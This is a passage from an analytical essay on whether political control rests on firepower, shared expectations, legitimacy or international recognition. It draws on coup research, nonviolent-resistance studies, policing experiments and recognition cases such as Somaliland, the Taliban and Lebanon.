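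In the officers' game, a law making mutiny a capital crime would not create the loss of 9 by itself, because the officers themselves would have to enforce it. If they all expected a coup to succeed, the law would probably make no difference. A law can matter much more when officers are unsure what the others will do. Suppose a president dies and two equally strong generals could replace him. If the law names one, officers who don't care which general wins have a reason to follow the named one, because they expect the others to do the same.

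### Expecting obedience and believing in a right

People may obey a ruler because they expect everyone else to, or because they think he has a right to rule. The second reason is what Weber meant by legitimacy. Hume's phrase about "our own opinion" and "the presumed opinion of others" covers both reasons, which are easy to confuse but have different effects in the game.

Suppose an officer believes in the ruler's right to rule, so that guilt would lower his payoff from joining any coup by *d*, whether or not it succeeded. He now joins only if 11p is greater than 9 + d. If *d* is 1, he needs to be 91 per cent confident of success. If *d* is 3, he would need to be more than 100 per cent confident, so he stays loyal even when he is certain that the coup will win. A harsher penalty for failed plotters could not keep him loyal in that case, because he would not expect to face it.

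A ruler doesn't need many such believers. If a coup needs 60 of the 100 officers and 41 would never join, it can't succeed. Once the other 59 realise this, they will stay loyal too, even if they think the ruler is a fraud. With only 20 believers, the other 80 could carry out a coup, and whether they did would again depend on what they expected of one another.

Beliefs about rights can also weaken a ruler. An officer who considers the president a usurper, and would get satisfaction worth 5 from opposing him, would join a coup even if he thought it had only about a 36 per cent chance of success.

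The two kinds of obedience are very difficult to tell apart in quiet times. Every officer salutes, and under a dictatorship few will admit to an interviewer that they are insincere. The difference should become visible when the ruler is clearly losing. Officers who obeyed because others did should change sides quickly, while believers should resign, go into exile with him or keep fighting. But an officer who has committed crimes for the old government may fight on without being a believer, because he expects no mercy from the new one.

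People who obey because they expect others to obey may come to believe that they ought to. Hume thought that antiquity "always begets the opinion of right", and this is plausible for people who have obeyed a dynasty all their lives. A monopoly that began with only mutual expectation could then gain believers who would defend it after the expectation had gone.

### Are these only beliefs about who is strongest?

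A defender of the firepower account could accept everything in the game and argue that it supports his view. The officer joins when he thinks the coup will succeed, and it will succeed if the plotters are stronger than the loyalists. The norm we have described would then be a belief about which side is stronger.

A ruler's strength, like a bank's, can depend heavily on what people expect. If enough depositors expect a bank to fail, they will withdraw their money and make it fail. In the game, the government is stronger if the officers expect it to be and weaker if they don't, so either belief turns out to be correct. Counting every rifle beforehand therefore wouldn't show which side was going to win.

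Something other than the weapons must therefore settle what the officers expect, and a title can do this even when its holder is helpless. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, before he was nine months old. His uncles were experienced soldiers, yet they governed in his name, and he kept the throne throughout his childhood. The baby may have been safe because powerful men protected him, but that leaves open why they gathered around him instead of fighting over the crown. Perhaps each lord expected the others to accept the late king's son and was less sure that they would accept anyone else. Many of them probably also believed that the crown was rightfully his, so the case doesn't separate the effect of shared expectations from that of legitimacy.

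The objection is right that weapons limit which expectations can last. If ten officers controlled all the tanks and the other 90 had pistols, what the 90 expected of one another would matter very little. But the ten would still have to decide whom to follow, and Arendt thought that only robot soldiers could remove the human factor completely.

Past victories also shape expectations. Officers who have watched a president crush three mutinies will probably expect him to crush a fourth, even if half of his tanks no longer run. Expectations can therefore preserve the effect of firepower after much of it is gone, and people may be slow to notice that a government has become weak. Arendt observed that powerless regimes have sometimes lasted for a long time because nobody tested them.

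If loyalty and revolt are both stable, the norm account is compatible with either, and anyone can easily explain a failed coup afterwards by saying that the officers must have expected it to fail. Testing the account requires evidence about expectations that doesn't come from the outcome, such as what the officers said to one another beforehand or whether a public event changed their minds while the balance of weapons stayed the same.

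## What do coups, mutinies and mass protests show?

During a coup, soldiers may change whom they obey within hours, while the country's stock of weapons stays almost the same. Coups therefore come closer than most events to testing whether obedience can shift without a change in firepower. They give good evidence that armed people tend to back whoever they expect to win, but weaker evidence that belief in the ruler's right to rule keeps them loyal.

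### What Ghanaian officers said

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 for his book *Seizing Power* (2014). He also spent 300 hours talking to people who had taken part in ten attempts in Ghana, according to a post of his quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016). He concluded that a coup is more like the coordination game in the previous section than a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

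Most of the officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They said they chose the likelier winner out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). Many also dreaded a civil war. In an interview with Democracy Paradox, *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh described officers who backed a side they disliked once it began to win, because they thought stability mattered more than their own politics. Such officers have a reason to join the majority even if nobody would punish them for staying out.

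The plotters gave very little thought to how the public would react and mostly assumed that people would support them. Singh also found no sign in his worldwide data that unpopular coups were more likely to fail.

These interviews are unusually direct evidence about expectations, but officers may remember their motives selectively. Saying they wanted to avoid bloodshed is more flattering than admitting they were frightened, and safer than admitting they hated the president. Orbach also objects that seven of the eight cases Singh examined closely come from Ghana. Officers in a country with stronger ideological or religious loyalties might behave differently.

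### Why generals succeed more often than colonels

Singh sorted coup attempts by the rank of their leaders. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* (Hale, 2018) gives Singh's success rates. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) later compiled data on 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017, but classified leaders by whether they belonged to the political elite rather than by rank.

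| Study | Leaders of the coup | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Singh | Generals | almost 70% |
| Singh | Majors to colonels | just over 40% |
| Singh | Captains and below | under 30% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | Officers in the political elite | 76.4% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | Other officers | 29% |

Singh's explanation is that officers expect one another to follow a general. A general can therefore telephone the other commanders and make the coup seem settled before anyone fires a shot. If a captain made the same calls, the commanders would expect him to be arrested.

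In *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, Sutton (2016) points out that a higher rank may simply bring more hard power. The figures for the middle ranks fit this explanation poorly. Majors and colonels command the units that do the fighting, so if direct control of weapons decided coups, we would expect them to do at least as well as generals. A general can order several colonels to move at once, but this gives him more force only if they obey, and their obedience is what we are trying to explain.

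The difference could also come from when generals choose to act. They have comfortable careers to lose and better information about the government, so they may attempt a coup only when it is already weak. Their success rate would then be high even if rank gave them no advantage once the coup began.

### Why plotters seize broadcasting stations

Coup plotters often try to capture a radio station early, even though it has little military value. Singh thought this was because a broadcast creates common knowledge among the commanders. The coup succeeds if they all believe the plotters' claim to have won and fall into line.

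Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, use a type of model that helps explain why shared information matters. Suppose each officer makes his own, slightly inaccurate, estimate of the government's strength. Let *s* be the share of officers who must join for a coup to succeed. An officer who is undecided doesn't know whether his colleagues are more or less optimistic than he is. If the estimates are accurate enough, he should treat every turnout from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, so the chance that enough officers join is 1 − *s*. If he would gain *b* by joining a successful coup and lose *k* by joining a failed one, he joins only if:

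1 − s > k/(b + k), or s < b/(b + k)

In our earlier game with 100 officers, joining was better than staying loyal by 2 if the coup succeeded and worse by 9 if it failed. The limit is 2/11, or about 18 per cent of the officers, so a coup that needed 60 would never start. Private doubts about what others think are enough to stop it. A convincing public announcement could remove those doubts and make a coup possible with the same officers and weapons. But Baker and colleagues note that laboratory experiments have given only limited support to this way of predicting how people coordinate.

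In April 1967, a Ghanaian lieutenant named Samuel Arthur captured the broadcasting station in Accra with about 120 men and announced that the government had fallen. Singh thought Arthur came close to succeeding because senior officers couldn't tell how much support he had. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, however, suggests that loyalty mattered more than the broadcast, because middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters.

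The Turkish coup attempt of July 2016 is a harder case for Singh's theory. The plotters seized the state broadcaster and announced that they were in charge. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then appeared on another channel by mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said the plotters had undermined their announcement by making a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. A general who shows his face takes a personal risk, which suggests that he expects to win. This is plausible, but if we judge a broadcast by whether the coup succeeded, no failure can count against the theory. Orbach thinks the crowds mattered and Singh was too quick to dismiss civilians.

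### Madrid, Moscow and Seoul

On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and 200 members of Spain's Civil Guard stormed the lower house of parliament and took its members hostage. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. The plotters claimed to have the support of King Juan Carlos, and several regional commanders hesitated. The king telephoned the commanders that evening and appeared on television in military uniform after one in the morning to oppose the coup. Milans withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered later that day.

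Singh told On the Media that the king defeated the coup with his broadcast. The king's telephone calls had probably already settled the position of some commanders, but in either case officers changed course because of what he said. He had brought no additional troops. Alberto Oliart, who became defence minister a few days later, recalled what General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the commander in Madrid, had told him. Quintana said he had stopped the coup because the king ordered him to, and would have attacked parliament if the king had ordered that. He believed the king was entitled to command him, with hardly any limit on what the king could order.

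Orbach describes a similar event in Tokyo in February 1936. Junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into the city centre, and the army's leaders were divided over whether to support them. Once Emperor Hirohito insisted that the army put down the revolt, no important officer would back it. Many soldiers considered the emperor divine, and even a general who privately doubted this would still have expected the others to obey him. The emperor's legitimacy therefore affected which side the officers coordinated on.

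The Soviet plotters of August 1991 had far more force than their opponents. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB security service. They detained President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, who had won the Russian republic's presidential election two months earlier, organised resistance from the republic's parliament building with few troops of his own.

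In Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, Yeltsin's side won by spreading the impression that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, cancelled an assault on the parliament and gave up soon afterwards. But officers in the KGB's elite Alpha unit later said they had been unwilling to attack a building surrounded by civilians. So the coup may have failed partly because of a norm of restraint, regardless of who the soldiers thought was winning. Under either explanation, comparing the two sides' tanks would have predicted the wrong winner.

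Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's elected president, was in command of the army when he declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. His military commander issued a decree banning political activity. Special forces landed by helicopter at the National Assembly and broke into the building, while staff blocked the corridors with furniture and citizens gathered outside. At about one in the morning, all 190 members who had managed to reach the chamber voted to end martial law. The constitution requires a president to comply with such a vote. The soldiers began to leave, and Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it.

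Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. He did not carry out the order. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the vote had been possible because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted half-heartedly. The vote gave the soldiers the kind of public signal Weingast had in mind, but many were acting slowly on their orders before it. The plan was also hasty, and the helicopters arrived late. A better-prepared force might have locked the building before the members arrived, so the case doesn't show that coercion was bound to fail.

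### Why did Wagner stop?

The mutiny by the Russian mercenary company Wagner in June 2023 is harder to interpret. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had been feuding with the defence ministry, which wanted his fighters to sign contracts with it by 1 July. On 24 June his men took over the military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don without a fight. A column then drove north towards Moscow. It shot down several helicopters and a command plane, but ground forces barely opposed it. That evening, when the column was by his account 200 kilometres from Moscow, Prigozhin accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus and turned back.

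One explanation, which fits the firepower account well, is that he would have lost. He claimed to have 25,000 men, but outside estimates were much lower. They would have had to fight in a city of about 13 million people without air cover or secure supplies.

A second explanation is that nobody important joined Prigozhin. President Vladimir Putin called the mutiny treason on television that morning, and regional governors publicly declared their loyalty. The officers in our example could only join a coup or defend the government, but most Russian commanders on Wagner's route seem to have waited instead. Their passivity let Prigozhin drive a long way, but it would not have helped him govern. Each hour without a prominent defection also made a later one less likely.

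Prigozhin said that he had never meant to overthrow Putin, only to save Wagner and get rid of the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. He had an obvious reason to deny planning a coup, but his complaints had focused on those two men for months. If his account was true, the march was a form of bargaining, and he stopped when he got an offer. Hobbes had argued that agreements are unreliable without a power to enforce them, and this deal had no reliable enforcer. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

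These explanations are compatible. Prigozhin may have started out hoping to bargain, realised that no one was joining him and concluded that he couldn't take Moscow alone. Letting him pass is weak evidence that the soldiers rejected Putin's right to rule, since loyal soldiers armed with rifles might also avoid fighting an armoured column.

### Protests and defections

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. This is surprising if control depends mainly on who has more firepower, because the nonviolent campaigns had hardly any.

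Chenoweth and Stephan argued that nonviolent campaigns attract more people because joining a march is easier and less dangerous than joining a guerrilla army. A large crowd is more likely to include soldiers' relatives and neighbours. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected, which includes refusing orders to shoot, but armed rebels give soldiers a reason to stick together.

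Defections may partly result from the protesters' success, since soldiers desert a government they expect to fall. It can also be hard to say whether protesters or soldiers removed a ruler. In his interview with Democracy Paradox, Singh called the Egyptian revolution of 2011 both a mass protest and a coup. He said such movements succeed partly because soldiers won't fire on the crowds and are willing to push the leader out. This gives civilians a larger role than his book did, but they still rely on the army.

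Nonviolent revolutions have since become less successful. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, found that less than 34 per cent had succeeded since 2010, compared with 65 per cent in the 1990s. She suggested that recent movements were smaller and relied too much on street demonstrations, while governments had become better at dividing them. Only 8 per cent of violent revolutions succeeded in the same period, so the advantage of nonviolent revolutions over violent ones grew from about two to one to about four to one.

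Critics have questioned how the researchers classified campaigns. *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, 2018) showed that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns involved riots or attacks on police stations. Their success can't be credited to nonviolence alone, although the participants still had much less firepower than the state.

The comparison may also suffer from selection bias. Chenoweth and Stephan counted only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, so a protest that police broke up on its first day might not appear in the data. People may also choose peaceful protest where the government is already weak or reluctant to shoot, and take up arms where marchers would probably be killed. Controlling for regime type and state strength reduces this problem but can't remove it. The comparison is good evidence that unarmed people can defeat an armed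 government, but much weaker evidence that a particular rebel group would double its chances by disarming.

### Does belief in legitimacy make people comply?

Research on policing offers a more direct measure of legitimacy, because researchers can ask people what they believe. The American psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. Respondents were more likely to consider the authorities legitimate if they thought the police and courts made decisions fairly, even when a decision went against them.

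In a meta-analysis of dozens of such studies, *Procedural Justice Perceptions, Legitimacy Beliefs, and Compliance with the Law* (2019), Glenn Walters and Colin Bolger again found that these beliefs and compliance tend to go together. But most of the studies asked the same people about both at the same time. Someone who has never been in trouble may think well of the police for that reason, and someone who wants to look respectable may exaggerate both their respect for the law and their obedience. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that researchers had not yet shown that fair treatment causes people to obey.

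Experiments have given mixed results. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to the usual procedure or to a script in which officers explained themselves and invited drivers' views. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, although only about one in eight drivers returned a questionnaire. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford (2015) tried a similar experiment in Scotland, drivers' satisfaction and trust fell relative to the control group.

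*Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training*, by David Weisburd and colleagues (2022), describes a larger trial at 120 high-crime locations in three American cities. Crime fell by 14 per cent relative to places where officers had not received the extra training. But residents didn't report a significantly stronger belief that the police were legitimate, so it is unclear why crime fell.

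The best evidence that some people comply without coercion comes from a local church tax in Bavaria, which the church did not enforce. Nadja Dwenger and colleagues (2016), in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, found that about a fifth of the people who owed it paid at least the full amount anyway. A sense of duty seems the most likely explanation for many of them, though a few may have wrongly feared a penalty. The other four-fifths paid too little or nothing, which suggests that a government relying on duty alone would collect much less.

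None of these experiments involved soldiers deciding whether to shoot. A driver who dislikes the police may lose nothing by being polite to them, whereas an officer in a coup may risk his life. Studies of drivers and taxpayers may therefore not explain why armies obey.

### Which explanation fits best?

The best evidence for coordination is the testimony of Ghanaian officers who backed the expected winner whatever their politics. The Moscow coup also supports coordination over firepower, because the side with more tanks backed down when it doubted that the crews would obey. The success of generals is consistent with coordination too, but firepower explains it about equally well if a general can bring more troops. Their success may also partly reflect when they choose to act.

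Legitimacy is a more convincing explanation where soldiers defer to a particular person or rule. Quintana would have obeyed the king whether told to support the coup or oppose it, and Tokyo's generals abandoned a revolt that some of them had favoured. Even in these cases, each officer also had reason to expect the others to obey. The South Korean and Soviet officers who held back are better evidence of norms of restraint than of belief in a ruler's right to rule.

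Firepower and coordination explain Wagner's retreat equally well, and any account in which soldiers can refuse to shoot can explain why many unarmed campaigns succeed. Firepower still affects how many refusals a ruler can survive. Singh has said that long-established democracies and dictatorships both have few coups, and that he doesn't know whether this is because people accept these governments or because their security services catch plotters early.

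## What does legal recognition add to force and acceptance?

During a coup, officers may follow the general whom the constitution names as commander, or the president whom foreign embassies still deal with. The general's claim to their obedience comes from domestic law, and the president's comes from recognition by other states.

Domestic law determines which private bodies may carry weapons, from security firms to the trading companies that European governments once chartered. Other states can recognise a territory as a state and, separately, recognise a particular group as its government. A government that controls its own courts can usually authorise itself under domestic law, but it can't give itself foreign recognition.

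### When does a state exist?

The usual legal test for statehood comes from the *Montevideo Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty among American countries. It lists four qualifications: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. It adds that a state's political existence does not depend on recognition. Under this view, which lawyers call the declaratory theory, recognition acknowledges a state that already exists.

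Under the rival constitutive theory, recognition creates the state as a legal person, much as a registrar creates a marriage. It is unclear under this theory how many countries must recognise a state for it to exist. If one country recognises a breakaway region and its neighbour doesn't, the region seems to be a state for the first country but not for the second.

The fourth qualification is a problem for the declaratory theory, because a government can hardly conduct foreign relations if nobody will deal with it. States also sometimes withhold recognition from a territory with a working government. Rhodesia's white-minority government declared independence in 1965 and ran the country for more than a decade, but no state formally recognised it.

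Under the Montevideo Convention, an existing state's rights "do not depend upon the power which it possesses". A government that loses half its territory to rebels still has a legal claim to the whole territory. Much of the evidence on whether that claim helps the government survive comes from Africa.

### Why weak African states survived

Jackson and Rosberg (1982), in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, judged that the governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia and Uganda could not claim the monopoly on force that Weber's definition of a state required in 1981. There had been more than 41 successful coups in sub-Saharan Africa since 1958. Yet no country there had broken up through internal war or lost territory to a neighbour. In the Europe that Tilly describes, states this weak would often have disappeared.

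Jackson and Rosberg argued that weak African states survived because other states upheld their borders. African nationalists had won independence colony by colony, so they came to accept the colonial borders, however arbitrary. Most governments feared secession at home, which gave them good reason not to encourage it in neighbouring states. The Organisation of African Unity, founded in 1963, turned this shared interest into rules, and membership of the United Nations and other bodies confirmed each state's right to exist. Outside powers usually sent troops only when a government invited them.

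Transkei and Lesotho, in southern Africa, show the difference recognition could make. South Africa declared Transkei, one of its black "homelands", independent, but no other country recognized it. Lesotho, which South Africa entirely surrounds, became independent from Britain with general approval. Jackson and Rosberg thought Transkei was as much a functioning state as some other African territories, and suggested that it would probably last only as long as apartheid. South Africa reabsorbed it in 1994, while Lesotho is still independent. But South Africa had created and financed Transkei, so lack of recognition was not its only weakness.

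Tanzania's army invaded Uganda and overthrew Idi Amin in 1979. Jackson and Rosberg cited this as evidence against the idea that African borders lasted because no army was strong enough to move them. Tanzania left Uganda's borders alone, as their theory predicts, but a poor country may not have wanted to pay for a permanent occupation.

Recognition protected borders much better than it protected rulers, and it may even have encouraged coups. The philosopher Thomas Pogge pointed out in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that whoever seizes a country's government can usually borrow in its name and sell its natural resources. Suppose a general could either secede with his province, which is certain to succeed and would bring him $10 million a year in taxes, or attempt a coup with a 40 per cent chance of success. If the capital brings in $15 million a year in taxes, the coup is worth $6 million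 a year on average, so he secedes. If foreigners also lend $20 million a year to whoever holds the capital, the coup is worth $14 million, so he attempts it instead of seceding.

Englebert (2009) argues in *The Resilience of the African State* that recognition also gives less powerful officials what he calls legal command, the ability to control people and take money from them through the law. A district official can charge for a permit even if the capital hardly pays him, because he represents the recognised state. Leaders who might otherwise have led a secession often prefer such a job.

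Later events support Jackson and Rosberg only in part. Eritrea joined the UN in 1993 and South Sudan in 2011, each after the government it was leaving had agreed to the separation. But both agreements followed decades of war, so separatists could sometimes use force to obtain the consent they needed for recognition.

### Somaliland, Afghanistan and Lebanon

Control and recognition don't always go together. The table shows three cases in late 2026.

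| | Control at home | Who recognises the state | Who recognises the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somaliland | Most of the territory it claims | Israel, and few if any others | Israel, and few if any others |
| Afghanistan under the Taliban | Nearly all of the country | Nearly all states | Russia |
| Lebanon | Incomplete, because Hezbollah has its own forces | Nearly all states | Nearly all states |

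Somaliland broke away from Somalia in 1991 after the central government collapsed. The Media Line's *From Hargeisa to Berbera* describes how it built its own elected government, security forces and currency. Yet no UN member recognised it until Israel did on 26 December 2025, and the African Union demanded that Israel reverse the decision. According to the Atlantic Council's *After Israel's recognition of Somaliland, what comes next?*, no other UN member had followed by early 2026.

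Israel's ambassador presented his credentials in Somaliland on 1 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel promises Somaliland recognition will remain unchanged under new gov't* reported that Israeli sources had reassured Somaliland's leaders, who had worried about what Israel's next government would do. The Montevideo Convention calls recognition "irrevocable", but Israel isn't a party to it.

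Somaliland kept control for 34 years without recognition from any UN member. Its control was never complete, and in 2023 clan forces who wanted to remain part of Somalia drove its army out of the eastern city of Las Anod. Somalia's government was recognized throughout the past decade but depended on African Union troops to protect it from insurgents. Isolation may have helped Somaliland. Nicholas Eubank argued in *Taxation, Political Accountability and Foreign Aid* (2012) that its government had to bargain with its people for taxes because it couldn't get much foreign aid.

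Governments can deal with whoever controls a country while refusing to recognise them as its government. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and no country recognised them as Afghanistan's government until Russia did in July 2025. Russia was still the only one in November 2026, according to an Associated Press report on WOKV, *Russian delegation visits Afghanistan to discuss trade and investment with the Taliban*. But China, Uzbekistan and the United Arab Emirates have accepted Taliban ambassadors, according to IANS's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia*. Taliban officials also went to Brussels in June 2026 to discuss deportations with 15 European Union countries.

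Lebanon has the opposite problem. Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Shiite party and militia, has an arsenal far larger than the state's, according to Massoud's *Why Lebanon's push to disarm Hezbollah faces major obstacles* (2026). The 1989 Taif accord, which helped end Lebanon's civil war, required all militias to give up their weapons and did not name Hezbollah as an exception, as Libnanews' *Accord de Taëf* points out. But Lebanese governments let the group stay armed because it was fighting Israel's occupation of the south.

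The government withdrew that permission in stages. In August 2025 it decided that only the state should hold weapons, and on 2 March 2026 it banned Hezbollah's military activities after the group attacked Israel. Hezbollah had moved weapons freely through parts of Lebanon for decades, according to Naharnet's *Cabinet convenes to debate Hezbollah's explosives case* (2026). In October, the authorities stopped a Hezbollah truck and seized half a tonne of explosives.

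The ban did not disarm Hezbollah. UN peacekeepers repeatedly saw unauthorised weapons in the south between June and October, according to Libnanews' *Lebanon*. Hezbollah's leader, Naim Qassem, refused to discuss a state monopoly on arms while Israel occupied Lebanese territory, according to *Sheikh Qassem* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. On 1 December the cabinet sent the explosives case to a special security court. Hezbollah's supporters blocked roads around Beirut, and a car hit and killed a soldier (Khaleej Times, *Lebanon govt hardens stance on Hezbollah; soldier killed in street protests*, 2026). On 4 December, the fourth day of unrest, Houssari's *Hezbollah warns of 'surprises' as clashes with Lebanese army continue* (2026) reported the arrest of 17 people accused of throwing hand grenades.

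Lebanon fits Basu's argument that a law can't make people follow a pattern of behaviour that wouldn't sustain itself. In January, a senior army official made much the same point in The National's *Israel warns Lebanese army efforts to disarm Hezbollah encouraging but not sufficient* (2026), saying it was impossible for the government to give the army an order that soldiers couldn't carry out. They could stop a truck, but disarming the whole group might have started a civil war. The case doesn't isolate the effect of the ban, because two wars with Israel had also weakened Hezbollah.

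### What recognition supplies in practice

Recognition can bring a government resources that its own population doesn't provide.

Only countries can join the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, so Somaliland can't borrow from them. Somalia's recognized government secured about $4.5 billion of debt relief in 2023, although it controlled only part of the country. Private money may also be harder to get without recognition. Investors remained wary of Afghanistan partly for this reason, according to Khaleej Times' *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban builds diplomacy despite lack of recognition* (2026).

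**Assets abroad.** Bisset explained in *Russia becomes first country to recognize the Taliban government* that the Taliban can't use billions of dollars of Afghan government money held in American institutions. Russia's recognition couldn't release the money, because those institutions follow American law. Even American recognition might not be enough, since sanctions and lawsuits also block access.

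**Weapons.** A recognised government can usually buy arms openly. Somaliland is seeking air-defence systems from Israel because it fears Turkey's military presence in Somalia. But Iran armed Hezbollah for decades without treating it as Lebanon's government, so a group with a determined sponsor can get weapons without recognition.

Recognised governments can sign treaties that bind their successors, and they can join international organisations. Unrecognised groups can still make deals. For example, the United States signed its 2020 withdrawal agreement with the Taliban while stating in the text that it did not recognise them as a state.

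**Foreign troops.** International law generally lets a recognised government invite foreign troops, but normally treats troops invited by rebels as invaders. When rebels invaded Zaire's copper-mining province of Shaba in 1977 and 1978, President Mobutu's army couldn't stop them. Jackson and Rosberg describe how Morocco, Belgium, France and the United States helped save his government. His legal standing brought him firepower that his own army couldn't supply.

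### Has recognition made conquest rarer?

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. By her count, 66 of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000 died, about three-quarters of them violently. States caught between two rivals were especially vulnerable, as Poland was in 1939. After 1945 violent state death almost stopped, although North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 was an exception.

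Fazal attributed this to a norm against conquest, which the United States strongly supported after the Second World War. She also found that strong states continued to invade weaker ones, but became more likely to replace the government than to annex the country. This would fit a norm that protected a state's existence but not its rulers.

But much else changed around 1945. Nuclear weapons made some wars too dangerous, and the superpowers protected their allies. Nationalism made occupation harder, while trade gave countries an easier way to get what they wanted. Several of these changes would also give an invader reason to install a friendly government rather than run the country itself, so Fazal's evidence doesn't clearly separate their effects from the norm's.

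The norm also has limits. Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but countries kept trying to seize smaller areas. Russia has claimed to annex several Ukrainian regions since 2014, and few countries have recognized those claims. The lack of recognition hasn't removed the Russian army, though it may have made foreign governments more willing to arm Ukraine.

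Kuwait is a stronger case for recognition. Iraq overran the country within two days in August 1990 and announced that it had annexed it. The UN Security Council declared the annexation void and later authorised force, and an American-led coalition restored the Kuwaiti government in 1991. Kuwait's oil was another reason to act, so we can't know whether the coalition would have done the same for a poorer country.

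### Does recognition only register power?

Legal recognition depends on more than who controls a territory. Somaliland waited 34 years for it, and the Taliban did not get it soon after they took Kabul. These cases count against sceptics who think international law merely describes what powerful states have already decided, including the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who has called it fake.

A better version of the objection is that recognition reflects the interests of the states that grant it. The Standard's *Why Israel's recognition of Somaliland is about political alliances, not legal principles* makes this argument, and Israeli officials have linked their decision to countering Iran and the Houthis in Yemen. Russia wanted more influence in Central Asia and help against Islamic State, according to TRT World's *Russia recognises Taliban rule*. But these motives don't show that recognition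 has no effect, because a government can benefit from recognition whatever the reason for granting it.

Venezuela offers a better test, because recognition changed there while the army stayed with the same ruler. In January 2019 the United States recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro, and dozens of other countries backed Guaidó too. Guaidó's appointees took over Citgo, a large Venezuelan-owned oil refiner in the United States. Maduro's officials also failed to withdraw gold from the Bank of England, after British courts gave weight to the British government's recognition of Guaidó. But Venezuela's generals continued to obey Maduro, and the opposition ended Guaidó's interim presidency four years later. Recognition affected control of these assets because American and British institutions obeyed their own governments, which had the power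 to enforce their decisions. It gave Venezuelan officers a reason to reconsider their loyalty, but not a strong enough reason to change sides.

### Recognition without control

Recognition can't replace soldiers who are willing to fight. The Afghan government that fell in 2021 had a seat at the UN, foreign funding and an army better equipped than the Taliban. As American troops withdrew, many of its soldiers surrendered or went home. The Taliban entered Kabul nine days after capturing their first provincial capital.

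Recognition alone can preserve a legal claim for decades. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, but the United States refused to recognize the annexation and froze the three countries' assets. Their diplomats kept missions in America open for half a century, partly with that money. This legal standing did little to end the occupation, but when Soviet power collapsed in 1991, many governments treated the Baltic countries as old states recovering their independence.

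## Can norms support powers held outside the state?

The English East India Company ruled much of India with its own army, but Parliament could change its right to rule and ended that rule in 1858. Most private holders of a powerful capability have also depended on a government's permission, though criminal gangs have gained some acceptance without it.

### What has to be in place

Suppose a company owns the only bridge into a town, and an act of Parliament lets it charge a toll of one penny. The act publicly establishes who may run the bridge, so travellers know whom to pay. The company depends on gatekeepers turning up for work and travellers paying instead of climbing the gate. A board shows the price, so anyone can see that a gatekeeper who demands sixpence is cheating. A magistrate can then fine the company, and Parliament can hand the bridge to somebody else.

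Shared expectations would have much less effect if any of these conditions were missing. Without the act, two companies might both demand the toll. If a machine worked the gate and nobody could climb it, the company could ignore what people thought. Without the board, each traveller might pay sixpence without knowing that others had been overcharged too. Without a magistrate or Parliament to step in, the whole town could know about the cheating and still have to pay.

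The table shows how far five private powers meet these conditions.

| | Public rule on who may hold it | Whose cooperation it needs | Visible standard for abuse | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Charters and acts of Parliament | Indian soldiers and taxpayers, British lenders | Vague at first, clearer after 1773 | Parliament |
| Privateers | Government licences | Crews, ports, buyers of captured goods | Rules on which ships they may seize | Special courts, navies |
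| Military companies | Contracts and some licences | Staff, clients, host governments | Laws of war, criminal law | Courts, often in another country |
| Medellín's gangs | None in law, but residents know the borders | Members and residents | Local expectations about order and fees | Police, larger criminal groups |
| Starlink in Ukraine | Unclear | SpaceX's engineers, the US government | None that is public | Mainly the US government |

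### The East India Company

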